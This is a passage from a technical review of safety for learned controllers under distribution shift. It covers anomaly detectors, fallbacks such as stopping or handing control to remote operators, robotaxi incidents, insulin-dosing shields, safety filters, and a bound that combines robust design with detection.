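Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, measured how much warning a fallback needs. Their simulated robot arm, trained by reinforcement learning to pick up a box and move it to a target, succeeded in 99 of 100 normal runs. They then ran the policy 100 times under each of five changes to the task that were absent from training, and counted the runs in which the box dropped dangerously, either to the floor or from more than 10 centimetres above the table.

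The fallback was to stop moving the arm. For each run with a dangerous drop, the team recreated the starting conditions and froze the arm one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on, until freezing prevented the drop. They also tested three detectors, with thresholds that accepted 99% of normal steps. The table shows the results for the best detector, which scores the error in predicting the arm's next state. The numbers of timely alarms are calculated from the published rates.

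| Change | Dangerous drops in 100 runs | Preventable by freezing | Average warning needed (steps) | Drops with a timely alarm | Runs without a dangerous drop that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 12.6 | 51 | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 18.9 | 13 | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 16.3 | 29 | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 9.9 | 9 | 52% |
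| Box that moves by itself | 68 | 27 | 20.2 | 20 | 100% |

Of 198 dangerous drops, the detector gave a timely alarm for 122. Another 29 were preventable, but the alarm came too late or not at all. Freezing the arm could not have prevented the other 47. Most of these involved the moving box, probably because it keeps sliding even when the arm freezes. A fallback that caught the box might have saved more runs than a better detector would.

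AUROC, the usual measure of detection, did not reflect these problems. On the moving box, the detector's AUROC for telling altered steps from normal ones was 0.98, but the detector gave a timely alarm for only 20 of 68 drops. The heavy box was hard to detect because its weight becomes apparent only once the arm starts to move it.

Stopping at every alarm would also have ended many harmless runs. The policy moved the heavy box to its target in 82 of 100 runs, and the box near the edge in 89, but the detector flagged more than half of the runs that had no dangerous drop. The alarms correctly signalled a change, but the change often did no harm. The experiment covers a single simulated task, and the team tried no fallback other than freezing.

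### One real alarm in 530

Every run in that experiment had something wrong with it. In normal use, dangerous conditions are rare, so most alarms are false, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is abnormal, and a detector catches 95% of abnormal runs but also raises alarms on 5% of normal ones. In a million runs, it would catch 95 of the 100 abnormal ones and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 530 would be real.

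Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector then misses more abnormal runs. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. If the scores of normal and abnormal runs follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would then catch only about a third of the abnormal runs instead of 95%. Conformal calibration would need at least 10,500 normal runs to guarantee such a low false-alarm rate.

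A second detector can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it has the same error rates and the system responds only when both raise an alarm, about 1 alarm in 29 is real, and the pair still catches 90% of abnormal runs. But two detectors that use the same camera often make the same mistakes, and waiting for both delays the response.

#### What the operators see

Real staffing figures show most clearly how alarms affect the people who answer them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars and over 400,000 rides a week. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help from remote agents.

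Suppose each ride counts as one run and the rates above apply. The agents would receive about 20,000 alarms a week, or 1.7 per agent per hour, which is a light workload. But each agent would see a real alarm only about once every 310 hours, or nearly eight working weeks. An agent who always answered "carry on" without looking would be right 99.8% of the time, which makes it hard to stay alert for the real alarms.

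#### What the passengers lose

A system that stops at every alarm cuts short one run in 20, and stopping can itself cause accidents. At the rates above, even a fallback that prevents every accident it is meant to prevent does more harm than good if it causes an equally serious accident more than about once in 530 uses.

False detections have injured people testing driverless cars. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, citing workplace injury data that TechCrunch obtained, reports that sudden braking was the most common cause of injury to testers at Waymo and Zoox. The cars often braked for debris that was not there.

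### Simple controllers, people and refusing to start

Engineers can hand control to a simple controller whose behaviour they can verify. Haider and colleagues describe a 2019 design in which a monitor switches control between a neural network and a safe fallback. Its designers argue that only the recovery system, not the network, then needs certification. But the verified controller takes over only when the monitor triggers the switch, so engineers need evidence about the monitor too.

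The handover must also happen while the simple controller can still recover, and that controller must work in the conditions that set off the alarm. The drone controller that Curcio and colleagues tested had a proof of stability, but it failed when they switched on a fan. If wind sets off the alarm, such a fallback could fail for the same reason as the policy it replaces. Robust safety filters are designed to allow for such disturbances in advance.

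Handing the decision to a person is usually the slowest response. Waymo gives a typical one-way signal delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. During the round trip of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, a car at 35 miles per hour covers 5 to 8 metres, and the agent still has to understand the scene. Remote help therefore depends on another fallback, usually stopping, that gives the agent time to think. Waymo's agents answer questions rather than drive the cars, and the software can reject their advice.

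Even with enough time, the person can be wrong. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, but did not crash. Waymo and the six other companies later told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but in this case Waymo's had not.

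Refusing to start leaves the most time to respond, because nothing is moving yet. For example, an operator can keep a drone on the ground if the forecast wind is stronger than its certificate covers. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police road block. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then suspended freeway driving across the country. Refusing to start removes the risk but also part of the service. It works only for conditions that people can recognise before the trip, so it does not help a car that is already on the road when conditions change.

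### A predictive shield for insulin doses

A predictive shield uses a model to forecast the outcome of each action before the system carries it out, and steers the policy away from actions with dangerous forecasts. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested one on simulated people with diabetes, for whom a policy recommends insulin doses and meals. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low within hours, while too little leaves it too high.

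The team trained policies with eight algorithms for reinforcement learning under a safety limit. Each policy learned from a single simulated patient and then treated others whose bodies responded differently to insulin. The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), with a target of over 80%. Seven algorithms achieved 83% to 89% on the training patients but 74% to 78% on new ones. The eighth achieved under 40% on both.

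The shield combines each of the policy's most likely insulin doses with every meal option and forecasts the patient's glucose. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield makes that action less likely. The forecasting model adapts to each patient by fitting a weighted mix of learned glucose curves to recent readings. If glucose is already below 60, the shield skips the forecast, blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates. The team switched the shield off between 60 and 80 because noise in the readings made it recommend carbohydrates repeatedly.

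The table shows how the shield changed time in range for new patients, in percentage points. The averages are calculated from the published results for the eight algorithms. The last column gives the number of algorithms for which glucose fluctuated more with the shield than without it.

| Patients | Average change | Range across algorithms | Larger fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, insulin pump | +4.5 | −0.2 to +8.1 | 0 of 8 |
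| Type 2, insulin pump | +7.8 | +2.0 to +14.2 | 2 of 8 |
| Type 2, no pump | +4.4 | +0.7 to +11.8 | 3 of 8 |

In one of the best cases, the predictive shield raised time in range from 81.5% to 95.1%. But a simpler shield with fixed rules often left patients worse off than no shield. It responded to high glucose with so much insulin that glucose fell too low, then recommended a meal, which raised glucose again. The fixed rules did better than the predictive shield only when the underlying policy was very poor, because the predictive shield can only choose among actions that the policy already considers likely.

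Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee for forecasts that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, never exceed the true glucose level by more than $\varepsilon$. If the shield allows only actions whose forecast stays above $70 + \varepsilon$, the true level stays above 70 with at least the same probability. The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10. The model's average error was 2.8 over a two-hour forecast, but an average does not show how often the error exceeds 10 for a new patient. The theorem also assumes that the shield blocks risky actions, whereas the shield in the experiments only made them less likely.

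A shield suits this problem partly because glucose changes over minutes and hours, which leaves time to compare many options before each dose, whereas a drone in a gust has a fraction of a second. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could still make the forecasts wrong, and they have not tested the shield on real patients.

### When the fallback does the harm

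On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which General Motors owned. According to Cruise's filing with the US road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car braked hard and steered right but still hit the pedestrian. After a collision, the software was supposed to either stay put or pull over, depending on the type of impact. It misclassified this one as a side collision, so after an initial stop the car tried to pull over with the pedestrian in front of it. NBC Bay Area reports that it dragged the person about 20 feet.

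The car had already stopped, so a lack of time did not cause this second injury. The fallback depended on the software's interpretation of the scene, which was wrong. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and said the updated software would have kept the car where it was.

Staying put worked better in a later collision, in which a Waymo car hit a child at low speed. The NTSB reports that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries.

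But staying put can also cause harm, especially when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

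The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) gives a harsher account. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving them in a particular order. That is difficult if the software and the remote agents treat each car separately.

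The base-rate calculation leaves out this problem because it treats alarms as independent. At 1.7 alarms an hour, an agent has plenty of time for each. If 1,500 cars asked for help at the same moment and 70 agents took half a minute over each request, the last car would wait about 11 minutes. Detectors are meant to detect changes that affect a whole fleet, so an operator has to plan for the worst hour as well as the average one.

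Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the number of requests but also removes a human check from some of those crossings. The company also paused its service during the power cut and brought its cars back to their depots in waves.

Engadget cites an insurance industry finding that Waymo's cars had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers last year, but crash statistics do not count the harm done when a parked car holds up an ambulance. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers and called on companies to fix the problem (*Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*).

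California has since set its own time limits in law. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. According to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, they must also direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official order. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the emergency provisions as in force since 1 July. According to SFCTA, San Francisco officials told the city's hearing on the power cut that Waymo had once taken almost an hour to respond.

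## What the two defences do together

Distributionally robust optimisation can reduce how often a policy needs a fallback. If anomaly detection reliably triggers that fallback, the policy need not cope with every change. Engineers therefore have a reason to use both defences, but the gain depends on whether each one works where the other fails.

### Which defence suits which shift

Robust design is the better defence when familiar situations become more or less common. In the jaywalker example a detector had nothing to flag, but a KL ball contains the rise in jaywalkers from 1% to 5% of encounters if its radius is at least 0.041. At that radius the worst-case failure rate is about 2.1%, which is a valid upper limit but about four times the example's real rate of 0.51%.

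Robust design also suits small, lasting changes in dynamics, such as slightly weak motors. The prediction error at each step is small, so an alarm sensitive enough to react would go off constantly. Adaptive control can also help, since Gahlawat and colleagues' controller keeps the real motion within a known radius. No practical radius covers a broken propeller, but the error in predicting the drone's motion jumps within a few steps, and a detector can react if the drone still has time to land.

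The two defences also handle different changes in sensor inputs. A Wasserstein ball can allow for a little camera grain, while a detector can flag that the drone is flying at night. For situations that the simulator lacks, usually only detection can help, because a ball large enough to include them tends to make the policy useless.

Some changes escape both defences. One is the cyclist missing from the replayed traffic, because a detector does not flag a street with a parked lorry as unusual. The detector also misses a change in frequency that exceeds the radius.

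### A combined bound

An ambiguity set contains distributions, so a single run is neither inside it nor outside it. To combine the defences, we can split the deployment distribution into two parts. A share $1-u$ of runs comes from some distribution in the ambiguity set, and a share $u$ comes from anywhere else. Let $w$ be the worst-case risk of the policy over the set, $a$ the false-alarm rate, $m$ the miss rate on the other runs, and $b$ the probability that the fallback fails after an alarm. Then

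$$P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; (1-u)(w + ab) + u\,\big(m + (1-m)\,b\big)$$

Inside the set, a run can fail because the policy fails or because a false alarm hands control to a fallback that fails. Outside the set, the bound counts every missed run as a failure, including runs where the alarm comes too late.

Suppose 5% of runs fall outside the set, the worst-case risk inside it is 1%, the detector misses 30% of outside runs and raises false alarms on 5% of inside ones, and the fallback fails 10% of the time. The bound is then

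$$0.95 \times (0.01 + 0.005) + 0.05 \times (0.3 + 0.07) \approx 3.3\%$$

Misses contribute most to the bound, at 1.5 percentage points. Policy failures inside the set add 0.95 points, fallback failures after false alarms add 0.48, and fallback failures after correct alarms add 0.35. Without the detector, the bound would be about 6%. With the detector but an ordinary policy, whose worst-case risk over the same set might be 4%, the bound would be 6.1%.

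The table shows what happens to the 3.3% when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Assumed value | Bound if halved | Bound if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs outside the set | 5% | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| Misses | 30% | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| Policy failures inside the set | 1% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Fallback failures | 10% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| False alarms | 5% | 3.0% | 3.8% |

The share of runs outside the set has the largest effect because it multiplies both the misses and the fallback failures that follow correct alarms. A larger radius reduces this share but raises the worst-case risk inside the set. Cutting the outside runs from 5% to 3% lowers the total risk as long as the worst-case risk inside the set stays below about 1.7%.

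Engineers can use the same formula to set the alarm threshold. Raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point is worthwhile only if it lowers the miss rate by at least 2.1 points. If fewer than about 0.8% of runs fall outside the set, this detector does more harm than good, because false alarms that end in a failed fallback outweigh the runs it saves.

The bound is calculated with the same 10% failure rate for the fallback everywhere, but the fallback probably fails more often in the unusual conditions that set off a correct alarm. If it failed half the time outside the set, the bound would be 4.7%.

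### Safety filters with a fallback in reserve

A safety filter passes a policy's commands to the motors while they are safe and otherwise hands control to a fallback. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that accounts for every distribution of disturbances in a Wasserstein ball.

At each step, the filter considers up to 50 moments at which the fallback could take over. For each moment, it simulates 1,000 runs in which the policy keeps control until then and the fallback finishes the run. It chooses the latest moment at which the risk is acceptably low. Because the filter checks that the fallback can still succeed from the state in which it would take over, it can hand over control before it is too late.

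Searching the whole ambiguity set at every step would take too long. The filter avoids the search by using a ball of infinite order, in which the disturbances in each run can differ from the simulated ones by at most the radius $r$. Let $H$ be the smallest safety margin during a run, and let $L$ limit how much $H$ changes when the disturbances change by one unit. Then

$$\max_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P)\le r} P_Q(H < 0) \;\le\; P_P(H \le L r)$$

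The filter can therefore sample only from the nominal distribution and count near misses as failures. For a simulated racing car, $L$ was 2 and $r$ was 0.25, so a run counted as a failure if the car came within half a metre of the edge of the track. The filter then uses the rule of Vincent and colleagues, corrected for comparing many moments, to turn the count into an upper limit.

Cherenson and colleagues first tested the filter on a simple simulated car that could not stop, with a fallback that circled away from obstacles. The car stayed safe in 96% of 25 runs. Four other methods managed between 4% and 28%, although for two of them the team also counted as unsafe any run in which the method found no workable plan. With 25 runs, the filter's true safety rate could be as low as 82%, at 95% confidence.

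On a racing circuit, the filter raised the share of safe half-laps from 76% to 92% and used the fallback only 2.3% of the time. For a simulated F-16 flying through a canyon, it raised the share of safe flights from 40% to 88%. The remaining 12% failure rate exceeds the filter's 5% tolerance. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers one decision at a time and requires a fallback with proven properties. The fallbacks for the racing car and the jet were designed by hand and not verified.

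The theorem also requires a known radius. In the test with the simple car, the researchers generated the true disturbances first and then moved each one by the radius to create the nominal distribution. This guaranteed that the true distribution lay inside the ball. More cautious settings reduced performance. Raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.5 lengthened the trip from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds. With an allowed failure rate of 1%, the fallback stayed active throughout and the car never reached its goal.

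A filter of this kind protects against known hazards under uncertain disturbances, but it cannot recognise a new hazard. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, address this by treating unfamiliarity as a hazard. Their filter uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, and steers the robot away from states where the model's uncertainty would exceed a threshold set by conformal calibration. They tested it in simulation and on a real robot arm. The filter can avoid a new danger only if the model's uncertainty about it is high.

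### Ambiguity sets that change size during use

A detector's score can also set the radius instead of triggering an alarm. Sung, Kim and Hovakimyan (2024), in *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, do this for a car that has to avoid another car. Their planner predicts how the other driver will steer and accelerate, then estimates from measurements what the driver really did. The difference at each step is $e_t$, and $\Sigma_t$ describes how uncertain the estimate is. The radius is

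$$r_t = r_{\max} \tanh(F_t), \qquad F_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30} e_{t-i}^\top \Sigma_{t-i}^{-1} e_{t-i}}$$

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. $F_t$ is nearly the same as the prediction-error score described earlier, averaged over the last three seconds. When predictions are good, the radius shrinks and the car can drive normally. If the maximum radius is 5, a single error of five standard deviations after a quiet period raises the radius to about 3.6 within a tenth of a second. Smaller errors have to persist to raise it that far.

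In the CARLA driving simulator, the other car turned left when the model had predicted that it would keep its steering steady. Over 20 runs each, a planner that relied on the prediction always crashed, one with the radius fixed at its maximum avoided a collision in 75% of runs, and the adaptive one avoided a collision in every run. With the fixed radius, the planner often could not compute a plan in time. The adaptive planner also used a better method of estimating the other car's state, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the radius. Engineers still have to choose the maximum radius beforehand, and the radius grows only after the other car has done something unexpected.

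*DRO-EDL-MPC* (Ham and Ahn, 2025) avoids that delay by using the uncertainty in the car's perception. Its network estimates an obstacle's position and a range of plausible means and variances for it. The ambiguity set contains the bell curves whose means and variances fall within the most plausible 90% of that range, so it grows when the network is unsure.

Each method ran 100 times in CARLA with a parked car as the obstacle, and 100 times with a motorcycle and the laser scanner at a different height. The position network had been trained only on cars. A planner that used a single estimate always reached its goal in the car test and always crashed in the motorcycle test. A planner with a fixed Wasserstein radius never hit the car and hit the motorcycle in 2% of runs, but it reached its goal in only 29% of car runs and 65% of motorcycle runs. The planner with the adaptive set reached its goal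 in 100% of car runs and 95% of motorcycle runs, and it hit the motorcycle in 2%.

This is good evidence that a fixed radius can be too large for ordinary conditions and that a variable one can avoid this problem. But a separate network, trained on a dataset that includes motorcycles, first located the obstacle in the camera image. If that network had missed it, there would have been no position estimate and no ambiguity set to enlarge.

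*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict the radius from current conditions. The training penalty steers the radius towards a chosen quantile of the forecast error. For the 95% quantile, it penalises a radius that is too small 19 times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount. The quantile is learned from past errors, so conditions absent from the training data have no influence on it.

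### Alarm thresholds that allow for a shift

The false-alarm rate in the combined bound has to hold for every distribution in the ambiguity set, but the ordinary conformal limit is not guaranteed after a shift. If the shift is at most $r$ in total variation distance, engineers can restore the limit by calibrating for $\alpha - r$ instead of $\alpha$. With 199 normal scores, a 5% limit and $r = 0.02$, the threshold moves from the 190th-lowest score to the 194th. If $r$ reaches 0.05, no finite threshold is high enough, and the detector never raises an alarm.

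Protecting an anomaly detector against a shift therefore makes it miss more anomalies, but the effect is the opposite for a monitor that predicts failures. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, predict the rest of a drone's flight and the margin by which it will meet its requirements, such as clearing obstacles. They subtract an allowance for prediction error from this margin, and calibrate the allowance on simulated flights. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the result is not positive, a drone can fail without an alarm only when the prediction error exceeds the allowance. Limiting how often that happens therefore also limits undetected failures. Protection against a shift enlarges the allowance, so the monitor raises more alarms.

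In their test, simulated drones flew among 14 obstacles at a target speed of 6 during calibration and 5.9 during "deployment". This change of less than 2% produced an estimated total variation distance of 0.17 between the prediction errors in the two settings. With the larger allowance, the monitor met the team's 20% limit on average. Without it, the monitor missed its target for the requirement that covered the whole swarm. At a limit of 10%, the allowance would have been infinite and the monitor would have raised an alarm on every flight.

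Under total variation, a slight change to every score counts as a very large shift. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes the shift with two numbers. Every score may move by up to $\varepsilon$, and a share $\rho$ of scores may move anywhere. The threshold is then a higher quantile, chosen to allow for $\rho$, plus $\varepsilon$. In the example above, with $\rho = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it would be the 194th score plus 0.3. A little camera grain moves every score slightly and is covered by $\varepsilon$, while a rare gust moves a few scores a long way and is covered by $\rho$. These guarantees are averages over possible calibration sets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) strengthens them to hold with high probability for the particular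 set an engineer has collected, which requires a slightly higher threshold.

Another option is to reduce the shift before allowing for what remains. SAFECAST does this by calibrating on runs with deliberate changes. Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, reweight the calibration data and train features that differ less between the two distributions. On six datasets, their prediction sets were 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method, and the shortfall from the promised coverage fell to 3.2%.

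*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to planning among moving obstacles. The method assumes that something observable, such as traffic density, indicates which conditions the vehicle is in. A generative model produces synthetic prediction errors for those conditions, and the planner avoids the region these errors imply, enlarged by a radius to allow for the model's own mistakes. The model was trained on five sets of shifted conditions and tested on ten. With the radius, the planner met its 90% target in all ten and was almost always safe. Synthetic data without the radius still led to safety violations when the vehicle planned its whole route at the start. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when the predictions were poor.

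### Shared blind spots

The combined bound is small because it multiplies the probability of an outside condition by the probability of a miss. This is valid only if the 30% miss rate holds for real outside conditions. If engineers take every input to the bound from one simulator, a single omission in that simulator can make them all wrong.

Suppose the simulator has no gusts. The engineers choose too small a radius because the simulated disturbances are mild. They test the detector on simulated faults that don't resemble gusts, and they test the fallback in still air. They calculate a bound of 3.3%. If 10% of real runs fall outside the set and the detector misses 90% of them, the bound should be about 10.5%, even if the fallback works as well as they think.

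Components that share a network can fail on the same inputs. Many filters work on a latent, an encoder network's compressed description of a camera image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that such a filter can distinguish scenes only by what the encoder keeps. If the encoder gives a safe scene and a dangerous one the same description, the filter must accept both or refuse both, and conformal calibration cannot recover the lost information. The study compares three remedies on a visual navigation task: adding a classifier to the existing encoder, including safety labels in the encoder's training, and training a separate encoder on safety labels alone.

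Resizing the set during use reduces the problem when the size depends on errors measured in the real world, but does not remove it, since the maximum radius or the network's uncertainty estimate still comes from earlier data. Rahaman and colleagues accept that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge, and estimate it from a few runs under the new conditions or from the most similar conditions on record. Zhao and colleagues had 500 runs at the new speed.

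The inputs to the bound therefore need real data, but some need more than others. If the fallback succeeds in all 29 staged trials, engineers can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 10% of the time under those conditions. If the detector catches all nine staged faults in time, they can say with the same confidence that it misses less than 30% of faults of that kind. They can estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary real flights. The share of runs outside the set is the hardest to measure, because runs aren't labelled with the part of the distribution that produced them.

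Counting failures in real runs is also a strong alternative to the combined bound. Ninety runs without a failure give an upper limit of 3.3% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, with no radius, detector or formula. The combined bound is worth the extra work mainly if engineers can do the dangerous tests on a closed track, or can reuse the results for the detector and the fallback when the policy changes.

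Existing experiments test parts of this argument. The Wasserstein filter, the planner with the adjustable radius, the drone monitor and the planner that used synthetic errors were all tested in simulation, with altered settings standing in for reality. Ham and Ahn trained their position network on recordings from real streets and tested it in a simulator, so their data sources did differ, but the transfer ran from reality to simulator. Seo and colleagues used a real arm, but they tested whether their filter avoids failures, not whether a calculated bound holds.

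None of these experiments measured all five inputs on a real system and compared the bound with the observed failure rate. If the true failure rates were 3.3% with a detector and 6% without one, a team would need roughly 750 real runs with the detector and 750 without it to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference.
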